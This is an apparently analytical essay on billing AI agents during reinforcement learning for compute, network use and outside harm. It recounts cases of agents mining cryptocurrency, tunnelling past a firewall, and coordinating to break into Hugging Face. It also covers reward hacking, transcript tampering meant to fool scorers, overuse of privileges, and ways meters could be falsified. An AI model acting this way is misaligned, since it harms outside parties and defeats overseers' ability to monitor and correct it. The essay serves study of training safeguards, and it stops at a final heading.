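The team that trained ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency, saw the first sign of trouble in a network record rather than in its training curves. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers early one morning. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like mining traffic.

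The team first suspected a badly configured network rule or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. It also found from the logs that the agent had started the actions itself.

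In one case, the agent opened a tunnel to an outside address, which could have given someone there a way past the firewall. It also diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining. The task prompts contained no instructions to do either, and the tasks didn't require them.

Training curves can expose a shortcut that raises the score. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model in training whose SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, which made the company suspicious. Mining, however, does not help an agent solve a software task, so it should not affect a curve of task scores.

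A token bill would have included only the text that started the mining and the tunnel. Graphics-processor time would have been the most direct measure of the mining, but Linux control groups don't count it, so the team would have needed another meter. *Let It Flow* also reports that the behaviour occurred outside the intended sandbox, so a meter limited to the sandbox's own processes might have missed it.

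Network charges could have covered both the mining and the tunnel, depending on what they measured. A charge per byte would have been nearly useless, because mining transfers little data compared with a package installation, and an idle tunnel transfers almost none. A charge for long connections to unfamiliar addresses would have worked better.

### Would a charge have changed ROME's training?

Suppose the meter had linked the mining to the right episode and added a charge c. Take a batch of eight attempts, of which k solve the task, including the one that mined. A solved attempt scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, apart from the charge. The attempt that mined falls below the batch average only if

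c > (8 − k) ÷ 7

If all eight attempts succeed, any charge will make training discourage the one that mined. If four succeed, the charge has to exceed about 0.57, more than half the value of solving the task. If the mining attempt is the only success, the charge has to exceed 1. These thresholds are only illustrative, because ROME's trainers used a different algorithm, which assigns credit to separate stretches of an episode.

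Li et al. and Ye et al. both limited their penalties for resource use to protect successful attempts. Such limits are sensible for saving tokens or tool calls, but if they were applied to penalties for harming outside systems, they would protect any harmful attempt that solved the task.

*Let It Flow* also doesn't report that mining improved the agent's reward, though it attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning. If the agent mined only occasionally while trying things out, a charge would rarely have applied during training, leaving few chances to discourage mining. The team instead created tasks with hidden opportunities to misbehave, such as by altering protected system files, and trained the model on examples of safe behaviour.

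### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack is a harder test of the idea because many agents acted together. It happened while OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking ability. The agents started communicating through an internal service that supplied software packages, and later used it to reach the internet. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seem to have wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored.

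According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The main events were:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and noticed forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| July 4 | Heavy agent traffic made the package service unavailable |
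| July 8 | Agents in a new round of evaluations reached the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

A charge per byte would have registered the heavy traffic in early July, a week before the break-in, so volume can be a useful warning even though it is a poor measure of harm. But most of the later internet traffic passed through the package service. A meter at the sandbox would have recorded this as traffic to a permitted destination, and only a meter where traffic left the package service would have shown the connection to Hugging Face.

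To charge for that connection, OpenAI would have needed a second meter on it and a way to link each outgoing request to an agent. Until early July, many of the agents shared one set of login credentials for the package service, so OpenAI couldn't have told them apart by login alone.

A charge during these evaluations wouldn't have taught the agents anything, because an evaluation doesn't change the model's weights. A charge during earlier training could have mattered. OpenAI says the first messages appeared during training runs in May, and that the main model behind the attack was in training while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. Axios reports that agents in one training run increasingly exploited their environment when their intended tools failed, and that some were rewarded for it. One copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate.

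The charge would have had to be large. OpenAI describes training tasks that depended on files the agents couldn't reach. If honest attempts at such a task all score 0 and a dishonest one scores 1, the charge on the dishonest attempt must exceed 1 to bring its score below theirs.

### Dividing the blame

Suppose someone valued the damage to Hugging Face at 70 solved tasks and divided the charge equally among 700 agents. Each agent would be charged 0.1 of a solved task, so it would gain from joining the attack if doing so raised its chance of solving its task by more than ten percentage points.

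The trainer could instead charge each agent for the harm that wouldn't have happened without it. Most of the 700 agents would then be charged close to zero, since the others would probably have carried on without them. Charging every agent the full 70 would be a strong deterrent, but an agent that passed on one message would be charged as much as the one that found the way in.

Charging a main agent and its sub-agents as one family doesn't solve this problem, because these agents belonged to separate episodes and had their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues also found agents that risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. Such an agent would be charged for work that benefits the others.

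Others also contributed to the harm. Hugging Face users had left credentials exposed on the public internet, and the company's systems had weaknesses. OpenAI had unintentionally given agents impossible tasks, and its staff had let the evaluation continue after the June alert. A trainer could reasonably charge the agents for all the harm as a deterrent, but the charge wouldn't measure how much of it they caused.

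### No copy and no agreed price

A trainer can isolate an agent's effects on a sandbox by comparing it with a second copy run without the agent, but can't do this with Hugging Face. Comparing the real service before and after the agent's run wouldn't isolate the agent's effects either, because other users constantly change it.

Even a perfect comparison would miss part of the harm, because reading confidential data can do serious damage without changing anything on the system that holds it. For example, the four private repositories were still there after the agents downloaded them.

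Trainers can look up the market price of processor time, but not of a copied repository. Hugging Face could count the hours its staff spent on repairs, but the rest of the loss depends on what the code contained and who sees it next. Hugging Face, its customers and OpenAI might all value that loss differently.

Harm may also be discovered too late to charge for it. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of July 12, but OpenAI didn't make the connection with Hugging Face until July 20. In training, the trainer may update the model many times in eight days, and can't change the score behind an update already made.

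A common answer to harm that often escapes notice is a larger fine. If one case in a hundred comes to light, a fine of 100 times the harm makes the expected penalty about right. This doesn't work under group relative policy optimisation, because the training code divides by the spread of the scores. In a batch of eight, if seven attempts score the same and one receives a huge charge, that attempt's final score is

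−√7 ≈ −2.65

whether the charge is 1 or 1,000. A huge charge also makes the differences among the other seven attempts almost disappear, so the batch teaches the model very little about solving the task.

Some trainers, including Liu and colleagues, leave out the division. Under their method, a larger charge would change the model more. But a mistaken charge would also have its full effect, and a single wrong report could outweigh everything else in the batch.

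### Simulated services

One way to avoid these problems is to give the agent an imitation of the outside service. ROME's training data included a simulated online shop, built from real product catalogues, where an agent could search for products and place orders. The team also simulated file systems and billing systems, and used language models to play some of the users. Final checks compared the result with the task, for instance by looking at which product the agent had bought.

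A simulated shop is state that the trainer controls, so the trainer can copy it, run it without the agent and undo everything afterwards. The obvious charge for an unwanted order is the amount the customer would have paid. For services that agents use often, such as email or billing, simulation is probably the best way to teach agents to avoid causing outside harm.

The trainer can charge only for effects that the simulation includes. A simulated Hugging Face would probably offer model pages and downloads, but the agents did much of their damage on the servers that run the site. A designer who hadn't foreseen the attack would have had little reason to simulate those servers.

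An agent may also behave differently if it recognises that an outside system is simulated. Jain reports that strong models can sometimes infer that they are being tested. In one task, an agent couldn't reproduce a bug because the sandbox contained a newer version of the program. It concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. A model that could recognise simulated shops in the same way might learn to be careful only in those shops.

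### Reports from the people affected

The owner of an outside system can often see damage that the trainer can't. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the intrusion itself and found that someone had accessed internal datasets and several credentials. A sandbox meter could not have identified which datasets and credentials were accessed.

Hugging Face didn't know whom to bill, though. After the announcement, eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company hadn't determined which model was behind the agents. OpenAI made the connection. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI investigated, asked for credentials to be revoked, and learned that they already had been.

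The ROME team had an easier job because it could match the times of the firewall's alerts to episodes. A trainer who wants to use outside reports should therefore keep boundary records, with the agent, destination and time of every connection, for weeks after each episode. Someone also has to check the reports, because a website's owner might blame an agent for a fault that was already there.

Charging only for reported harm also rewards an agent for harm that nobody notices. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. If a report could lower the score, hiding the damage would serve the same aim.

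Reports may therefore be more useful for designing later training than for setting charges. A trainer who learns of a break-in can recreate the situation with a simulated service, where the harm is visible immediately and the trainer can charge the agent before the next update.

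## What a full bill still fails to measure

If every meter described so far works, the trainer knows how much processor time, memory and network traffic each episode used, which files the agent changed and which outside systems it contacted. The bill would still omit access that the agent gained but hasn't used, and effects that arise after the episode ends. It would also give the agent a reason to interfere with the meters, and it would merely charge for some actions that the agent should never take.

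### Access that costs almost nothing to obtain

An agent fixing a failing test finds the password to a customer database in the project's settings and copies it into a notes file. This takes a few milliseconds of processor time and about 20 bytes of disk space, so the charge is close to zero. A month later, someone who reads the note could download every customer's records.

A company's accounts list what it owns as well as what it has spent. An agent's bill covers mostly spending, so it can miss things the agent now has, such as a password.

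Agents often take more access than they need, though usually, it seems, for convenience rather than to use it later. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could do the job, three of which had more authority than it required, such as an administrator's override. Six of the models used one of these powerful tools in more than 30% of tasks while ordinary ones were still untried. In 91 of the tasks, the powerful tools made a lasting change where a temporary one would have been enough. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were among the most careful models overall, but they chose a powerful tool in 16.5% and 6.6% of those 91 tasks, respectively.

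A narrow bill could make this worse. In these tests, each ordinary tool returned a temporary error the first time the agent called it, while the powerful tools worked immediately. Finishing with an ordinary tool therefore took at least two calls, so a charge per call would have favoured the powerful ones. *FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of excess access, reports that models prefer tools that require fewer details, even when they already have the details. Calls to those tools are probably shorter, so a charge per token would favour them too.

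A charge for gained options, like the one in attainable utility preservation, could cover the password in principle. But it would also apply when the agent logs in to a service the task requires or learns how the project works. The agent gains the use of the password as soon as it reads the settings file, even if it wasn't looking for one. An agent that read the whole project before editing anything could face a higher charge than one that guessed.

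Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose charging for access by the minute instead. An agent starts with a small amount of free access and borrows more when it needs it. The charge per minute is

s × Σ (h × w)

The sum runs over everything the agent has borrowed. The weight w measures the power of each item, for example 1 for reading a project and 3 for writing to it. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent has made many recent requests. The multiplier s depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination of three things: text from untrusted people, private data, and a way to change or send things outside. It is 1.5 if the agent has one of these and 3 if it has two, at which point the system does not grant the third at any price.

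Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent that has read public comments and has to repair a public project. It borrows permission to read the code for six minutes at 1.5 units per minute. It then adds permission to write, which raises the charge to 14 units per minute, and returns both permissions six minutes later. The total is 93 units. Borrowing both at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have cost 240. The agent therefore saves by giving access back early. A single charge for acquiring access wouldn't encourage this. The numbers are illustrative, and Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested whether agents respond to them.

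Their system can charge only for access that it issued. It has no record of a password that the agent found in a file, or of the secrets that OpenAI's agents read in the company's internal systems. An agent can still use what it read after returning access, so the system keeps a record of which of the three things the agent has had until the session ends. This also catches some legitimate work. An agent may need all three to copy private code into a public project, even when the owner wants it to.

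More metering can therefore narrow the gap for access that the trainer's own systems grant, but passwords left in a sandbox need a different remedy. The trainer can remove them before the episode or replace them with credentials that expire within the hour, so that a copy can't be used later.

### Costs that arrive after the episode

Suppose an agent has to compare two data services. It signs up for a free trial of one, which becomes a subscription of $20 a month after two weeks. The episode lasts 20 minutes, so the bill doesn't include any of the payments.

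Keeping the account open for longer would capture more of the later costs, but it would also delay the scores. A one-day window would still miss the subscription. A six-week window would include the first payment, but by then the trainer would have updated the model many times. Under group relative policy optimisation, every attempt in a batch would also have to wait for its score, because each score depends on the batch's average. The longer the trainer waits, the more other people's decisions affect the cost, since someone may find the service useful and keep it.

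Waiting also ties up machines. Keeping the median container on DeepSeek's platform open for a full day would make it last about 83 times as long as it does now. Pausing it would free up the processor, but scheduled jobs can't run while it's paused.

Resetting the sandbox takes far fewer resources, and trainers who discard their sandboxes already get the same effect. It removes scheduled jobs and saved files before they can consume anything more. But the agent learns nothing from a reset alone, because it gets the same score whether it leaves a job running overnight or cleans up. The trainer should charge the agent for whatever remains at the end before resetting the sandbox.

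A reset also can't undo changes outside the sandbox. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which studies agents that receive new instructions partway through a task, sorts actions into four classes. Some change nothing, some can be reversed exactly, some need a remedy that costs something, and some have no remedy. A reset handles the first two classes inside the sandbox. Cancelling the subscription belongs in the third if a payment has already gone out, and emailing a confidential file to a stranger probably belongs in the fourth.

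| Delayed cost | Longer window | Reset | Charge at the time of the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job scheduled for tomorrow in the sandbox | Catches it after a day | Removes it | Requires a guess about what the job will do |
| A monthly subscription | Catches payments within the window | No effect | Covers the expected payments |
| Notes left on a shared service for later attempts | Catches later use, if the service logs it | Works only if the trainer resets the service too | Hard to value |

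*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a version of the last column for deployed agents. A trusted program beneath the agent charges each action for the loss it expects to remain after any recovery, and adds the charge to a running balance. If the next action would push the balance over the limit, the program blocks it or refers it to someone. Several agents can share a balance. In the paper's example, fifty purchasing agents all buy at once in response to the same price jump. Each stays within its own cap, but only a shared balance shows that together they overspend.

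The trainer could estimate that customers keep such a subscription for five months on average, charge the agent $100 when it signs up, and refund the money if it cancels before the episode ends. The agent then has a reason to cancel. If the estimate is too low, though, training will favour that kind of obligation over others.

Estimates need checking, and a longer window helps with that. If a day is 83 times as long as a typical sandbox lasts, keeping one sandbox in a thousand open for a day adds about 8% to total sandbox time. The trainer can use what happens in those sandboxes to correct the price list without delaying any scores.

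### A reason to alter the meter

When an agent's score depends on a record of its processor time, the agent can gain by falsifying that record. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were rewarded only for solving the task. Each meter the trainer adds to the bill therefore creates another reading that the agent could benefit from changing.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse this problem in general in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. They separate two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the function that calculates its reward, which here would mean altering the prices or the program that adds up the bill. It can also give the function false information, which here would mean altering a meter.

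Everitt and colleagues illustrate false information with a gridworld in which an agent earns reward for diamonds that appear in the goal area. The agent can cover its own camera with pictures of diamonds, and earns the most by doing so. It has some reason not to, because it also uses the camera to find its way. They point out that this reason disappears if the agent and the reward function rely on different observations. Resource meters have the same problem. An agent doesn't need an accurate reading of its own memory use to fix a bug, so it loses nothing if the reading is wrong.

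The analysis shows that an agent may have a reason to tamper, not that it will. It also assumes that the agent tries to maximise the reward it receives, and a language model may not have that aim. But even without that aim, if one attempt happens to disturb a meter and ends up with a lower bill, training reinforces the disturbance.

Models have already interfered with the measurement of their own performance. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers cheated on its tests, and that OpenAI's o3 interfered with scoring and with the timing of its own programs. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to the trade publication R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5.6 documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated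 research results.

These were tests, so the models earned no reward by cheating. METR treats the behaviour as evidence of what earlier training had rewarded. It also found cheating more than 43 times as common on one set of tasks as on another. On the first set, the model could see the whole scoring program. METR suggests this and the difficulty of the tasks as possible causes. This is weak evidence for keeping the billing program where the agent can't read it.

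Everitt and colleagues look for designs that remove the reason to tamper. In one, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by planning to change the function later. This protects the price list under certain assumptions, but not the meters. To deal with false readings, they consider basing the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed plan reliably does the task, but the function in their proof rewards only that plan, and programming the plan directly would be easier.

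Everitt and colleagues also consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that had falsified its meter would still believe it had used the processor for an hour, and would be charged for it. This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly. They leave open whether training can make beliefs readable enough, so a trainer of language models can't rely on this method yet.

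Keeping the counters on a separate machine remains the practical defence, although Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will hold indefinitely as agents become more capable. Adding a second meter in a different place helps, because the agent would have to alter both by matching amounts. It helps much less if the second meter is inside the sandbox, since an agent with full control of the sandbox can probably change both.

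A trainer who catches an agent tampering could add a charge for it, but METR warns that punishing the detected cases also rewards cheating that the monitor can't detect. METR suggests repairing the flaw that made the cheating possible. The trainer could leave the affected attempt out of the batch, so that training doesn't reinforce it, and fix the meter before the next batch.

### When a charge becomes a price

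A charge sets what an agent pays for an action, while a rule forbids the action. A field study suggests that replacing a rule with a charge can increase the behaviour the charge was meant to prevent.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. From the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres fined parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for being at least ten minutes late. The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels per child. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week.

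| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals rose over the first few weeks of the fine, then settled at about twice their old level. They didn't fall when the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. The fine may have given parents information. Before it, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have expelled their child. Afterwards, they had reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. Or the fine may have changed how parents saw the teacher's extra time, from a favour they shouldn't abuse to a service they could buy. The researchers accept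 that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

The parents already had reasons to be punctual before the fine, and the fine seems to have weakened them. A trained model rewarded only for success is different because its score gives it no comparable reason to save processor time, so a charge for that time has no such reason to weaken. The charge also works without appearing in the model's input, so its effect doesn't depend on whether the model interprets it as a punishment or a price.

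The comparison fits better when earlier training has already given a model some restraint, such as a reluctance to use someone else's password. If using the password raises the score by more than the charge lowers it, training will gradually remove that reluctance. The small charge slows this loss, but it is a mistake to rely on one where a rule is needed. A trainer also can't assume that the model has the restraint to begin with. Yang and colleagues tested a model before and after training that taught it to refuse harmful requests. Its refusals rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%.

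The parallel is closer when a model can see the price list. Parkinson and colleagues want agents to see what each permission costs so that they can choose cheaper plans. But a model could also conclude, as the parents may have, that it is allowed to do anything on the list as long as it pays. Their proposed experiments comparing agents that see costs with agents that don't could help test this.

The point at which success outweighs a charge is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance of solving the task within the rules, q the chance when breaking them, d the chance that the meter records the violation, and c the charge, with success worth 1. Breaking the rules gives the higher average score if

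q − p > d × c

| Chance of success within the rules | Chance when breaking them | Chance that the meter records it | Charge needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 100% | More than 0.1 |
| 30% | 90% | 100% | More than 0.6 |
| 30% | 90% | 50% | More than 1.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 10% | More than 10 |

The charge that works on one task is therefore far too small on another, and the hardest tasks need the largest charges. Better meters raise d, which lowers the charge needed, but even with a perfect meter the trainer must still guess q and p for every task.

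Yang and colleagues avoid the guess by changing the order of the scores. An attempt that succeeds with ordinary tools alone scores 1. One that uses a powerful tool after trying every ordinary one scores 0.3. An attempt that uses a powerful tool too early scores −1, even if it solves the task, and most other failures score 0.1. Even after small adjustments for length and efficiency, an honest failure scores higher than a success that used a powerful tool too early. Subtracting a charge from the reward for success would give the same order only if the charge were above 0.9.

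A violation has to score lower than an honest failure. If it only counted as a failure, and every other attempt in the batch failed too, all the scores would be equal and training would not discourage the violation.

After training of this kind, which also included worked examples of good behaviour, an 8-billion-parameter model used a powerful tool too early in 27.0% of tasks, down from 64.9%. That is a large improvement if the aim is to shift the model's preferences, but it leaves too many failures if the model must never do this. A sandbox can block the action every time, as long as the agent can't get around it.

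Parkinson and colleagues use both a budget and a ban. In a simulated attack, a hidden instruction tells an agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent's budget runs out only after it has had access to eight private projects for between 11 and 18 minutes each, long enough to copy them. The ban on the forbidden combination stops the agent from publishing anything, however much budget it has left. They conclude that a budget limits how much access an agent holds but not how much harm it does, and that irreversible actions should be banned or require approval each time.

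Approval may be a weak barrier, because one vendor reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. A price suits resources like processor time, where some use is fine and only the amount matters. For actions like deleting a customer's records or using a stolen password, the trainer needs a ban that the sandbox enforces and a scoring penalty that success on the task can't offset.

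## Penalties for costs the agent could not help

An unpriced channel makes an agent's bill too low, but a bill can also be too high. Suppose a trainer expects a task to cost 0.2, but the bill comes to 0.4. Other agents may have kept the machine busy and slowed every command. The task may have needed a large calculation that the trainer didn't foresee. Or the agent may have run the project's tests twice before finishing, as a careful programmer would.

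All of these extra charges are false penalties, but they do different kinds of harm. Noise from the machine has nothing to do with the agent's choices, so training on it teaches the agent nothing useful. Charging for what the task requires can make giving up look better than succeeding. Prudent spending is a good choice, so charging for it can train the agent to stop being careful.

### When the machine is slow

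Zheng and colleagues ran one software task three times, and the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. At a price of 0.001 per second, the slowest run would have cost 0.18 more than the fastest. But the runs produced entirely different solutions, with different code changes and strategies, and the researchers attributed the variation to randomness in the model's reasoning. Part of the extra charge might therefore be fair, but the times alone don't show how much of the difference came from the machine.

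Isolating the machine's share requires repeating exactly the same work. Li and colleagues did this when they tested TideSand, their system for sharing machines between sandboxes. They recorded the model's replies during a run and played them back in a new sandbox, where the commands ran for real. In one test they repeated ten tool calls ten times each with different amounts of processor and memory. Smaller allocations made the calls slower and their times more variable.

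Contention can also change the success score. The AlgoTune benchmark scores agents on how fast their programs run. Li and colleagues rescored the same finished programs for 32 tasks on a machine whose sandboxes had been allocated more capacity in total than it had. The scores rose by 77% on average, with a standard deviation of 278%. On reserved hardware, they rose by only 1%, with a standard deviation of 5%. With TideSand, they fell by 4%, with a standard deviation of 14%.

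TideSand does this by delaying a tool call until the machine has room for it. The delay looks to the agent like a slow reply from the model. But a charge for total elapsed time would include that delay, so the trainer would have to start the clock when the command starts.

Huang and colleagues measured another source of noise on DeepSeek's platform. A processor core often runs two streams of instructions at once, which compete for the same circuits. When unrelated work filled half of the machine's capacity, each step of a chess program took 45.2% longer. Giving the other work a lower priority improved this by at most 3.4%, because it could still run alongside the chess program on the same core. When the platform also kept unrelated work off that core, the slowdown fell to 17.3%. The remaining slowdown came mainly from lower clock speeds and competition for memory bandwidth and shared cache.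 These figures describe one program at one level of load, so other work may slow down more or less.

Charging for processor time instead of elapsed time removes only some of this noise. A program uses no processor time while it waits for a free processor, but the same calculation takes more processor time when another program shares the core.

The noise also does not cancel out over many episodes. A 45% slowdown adds 27 seconds to a one-minute test suite but less than half a second to a one-second file search. On average, a busy machine therefore increases the penalty for heavy computation, even though the trainer did not decide to increase it.

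### How training magnifies small differences

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, can turn a few seconds of noise into a strong push. Fang and Sun's analysis showed that λ cancels when every attempt succeeds. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether their three runs passed. The runs took 294.3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 77.6, so if all three passed, the pushes would be about −1.39, +0.93 and +0.46 whatever the value of λ.

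The exact figures depend on the code. Some programs calculate the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of attempts, which makes the pushes −1.13, +0.76 and +0.37. Programs may also add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on designing molecules. With a constant of 0.0001, the price would have to fall to about 0.0000013 per second, or about 0.005 per hour, before the pushes halved.

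Suppose three attempts do exactly the same work but take 297, 300 and 303 seconds because of noise. The pushes are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so a meaningless difference of six seconds has almost the same effect as the 180-second difference between Zheng and colleagues' runs. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts, the division leaves only the sign of the difference. A difference of one second then has the same effect as a difference of one hour.

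*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further, claiming that the pushes grow without limit as attempts become more alike. Its formula for two attempts contradicts this, since the push is exactly 1 however small the difference between them. The danger is that a trivial difference gets a full-sized push, which can happen in batch after batch.

Adding a charge for time can also increase the number of such batches. The training code studied in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) discarded any batch in which all the rewards were identical, so a batch of eight successes taught the model nothing. With a charge for time, two attempts will almost never have exactly the same reward, so the code will keep those batches and the model will learn only from differences in cost. As the model learns to solve more tasks reliably, these batches will make up more of its training.

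Failures in the batch reduce the problem but don't remove it. A solved attempt falls below the average only if its charge exceeds the average charge by more than the share of attempts that failed. The size of the charge therefore matters, as it did for ROME's mining. If 15 out of 16 attempts succeed, an extra charge just above 0.0625 is enough, such as 63 seconds at 0.001 per second. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same problem for long answers and suggests choosing the penalty so that an answer with the top reward and average length never gets a negative push.

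### Training methods that keep the price

The simplest fix is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called Dr. GRPO, because the division gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or almost none of the attempts get right. Another method, RLOO, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO's pushes are the same as Dr. GRPO's multiplied by a constant, which is 1.5 for three attempts. MaxRL, one of the variants that *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares, divides by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation.

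The table shows the push on the slowest attempt under each method, assuming that every attempt passes.

| Method | 402-second run, at 0.001 per second | 402-second run, at 0.00001 per second | 303-second run against 300 and 297, at 0.001 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.22 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.108 | −0.00108 | −0.003 |
| RLOO | −0.162 | −0.00162 | −0.0045 |
| MaxRL | −0.153 | −0.00108 | −0.0043 |

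With the last three methods, a lower price gives a smaller push, and so does a smaller difference in time.

A trainer can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of tasks. *Part I* (2025), a study of training tricks for reasoning models, found that this worked better than using each group's own. As long as the batch includes some failures, the standard deviation stays large and a few seconds make little difference. If the model solves almost everything in the batch, λ starts to cancel out again.

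*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates a separate push for each part of the reward and applies the weights afterwards, so the trainer can set the price through the weight on the cost term. The method does little about noise, because it still divides the costs by their own spread. The 402-second run gets −1.39 times the weight, and the 303-second run gets −1.22 times.

Some evidence suggests that leaving out the division helps when rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better and more varied answers without it when a learned model scored the answers, and little effect when the scores were reliable. *Rufus-Air* (2026) left it out of one stage of agent training because the scores were noisy. It calculates that, with the division, a single success among 16 attempts would get a push of +3.75 whether it beat the failures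 by 1 or by 0.1. Neither tested charges for computing resources.

Other experiments give less reason to drop the division. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), the division changed average scores by no more than 0.003 in almost every comparison. When Liu, Dong and colleagues dropped it from tool-use training, their model learned to make correct calls but didn't reliably learn the required format.

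The different results make sense if the reward is usually pass or fail. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* notes that, with such a reward, a group of up to 16 attempts with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, so dividing by it multiplies differences by at most about four. A charge for measured time creates groups with a far smaller spread, so a trainer who adds one has a much better reason to drop the division than a trainer who scores only success.

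### Costs that the task requires

Peak memory use in Zheng and colleagues' tasks ranged from 197 megabytes to about 4 gigabytes, with scientific computing projects among the highest and command-line tools among the lowest. Even the lowest peak was mostly outside the agent's control, because the Claude Code program itself used about 185 megabytes, apart from what the agent's commands needed.

Suppose a solved task earns 1 and the trainer deducts 0.3 per gigabyte of peak memory. An agent that solves the lightest task loses 0.06 and scores 0.94. One that solves the heaviest loses 1.2 and scores −0.2. Giving up at once scores about −0.06, so training would favour giving up on the heaviest task.

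If every attempt at the heavy task used 4 gigabytes, the penalty would not change how the attempts compare. It does harm when an attempt can avoid it by not doing the work. To prevent this, the penalty has to be below about 0.26 per gigabyte if the agent is certain to solve the task, and below about 0.08 if it has only a 30% chance. A penalty low enough to protect attempts at the hardest and heaviest tasks may be too low to matter on the others, at least if the training method preserves the penalty.

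Some methods compare attempts at different tasks with one another, so every attempt at a task that needs a lot of memory looks bad, however carefully the agent worked. Comparing only attempts at the same task avoids this, which is a good reason to keep GRPO's subtraction of the group's mean reward even without its division by the standard deviation.

The software around the model also uses resources in ways the agent can't avoid. Zheng and colleagues say that Claude Haiku's setup used more processor time than GLM's partly because the local software had to process replies from a remote service. The model doesn't choose that software. A trainer can put the software in its own control group (cgroup) and leave that group's usage out of the agent's total.

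### Spending that was prudent

Agents spend much of their computing time running tests to check their work. Tests took 73.3% of the running time of Haiku's shell commands and 44.5% of GLM's. Tests also need far more memory than most other commands. With Haiku, 5% of memory jumps during tests exceeded 518 megabytes, while exploring files added an average of 4.5 megabytes. A charge for computing would therefore fall mainly on tests.

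Some of this testing is probably wasteful. In 85% of Haiku's tasks and 97% of GLM's, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and the longest series had 56 repeats. These series took up 7.4% of total running time with Haiku and 20.5% with GLM. Some repeats may have been useful, because the count covers only shell commands and the agent may have edited the code between runs. But exempting all tests would hide the wasteful ones.

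Tests are worth running even though they usually find nothing. If an agent solves a task 95% of the time without running the tests and 99% of the time when it runs them, running them is worth up to 0.04 of the reward for solving the task.

Suppose four of the eight attempts in a batch run the tests, four skip them, and nothing else affects the bill. All eight attempts pass in 78% of such batches. Standard GRPO then gives each attempt that ran the tests a push of −1 and each attempt that skipped them +1, however small the charge for testing. In most of the remaining batches, an attempt that skipped the tests fails, which favours testing, but the average push toward testing is only about 0.4. Over all possible batches, with a very small charge, attempts that ran the tests receive an average push of about −0.72. The agent would therefore learn to stop testing even if the charge were tiny and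 testing raised its success rate.

Without the division, the average push correctly favours testing whenever the penalty for running the tests is less than 0.04. It may still undervalue the tests, because the trainer's success check may cover less than the project's own tests do.

### What should an agent answer for?

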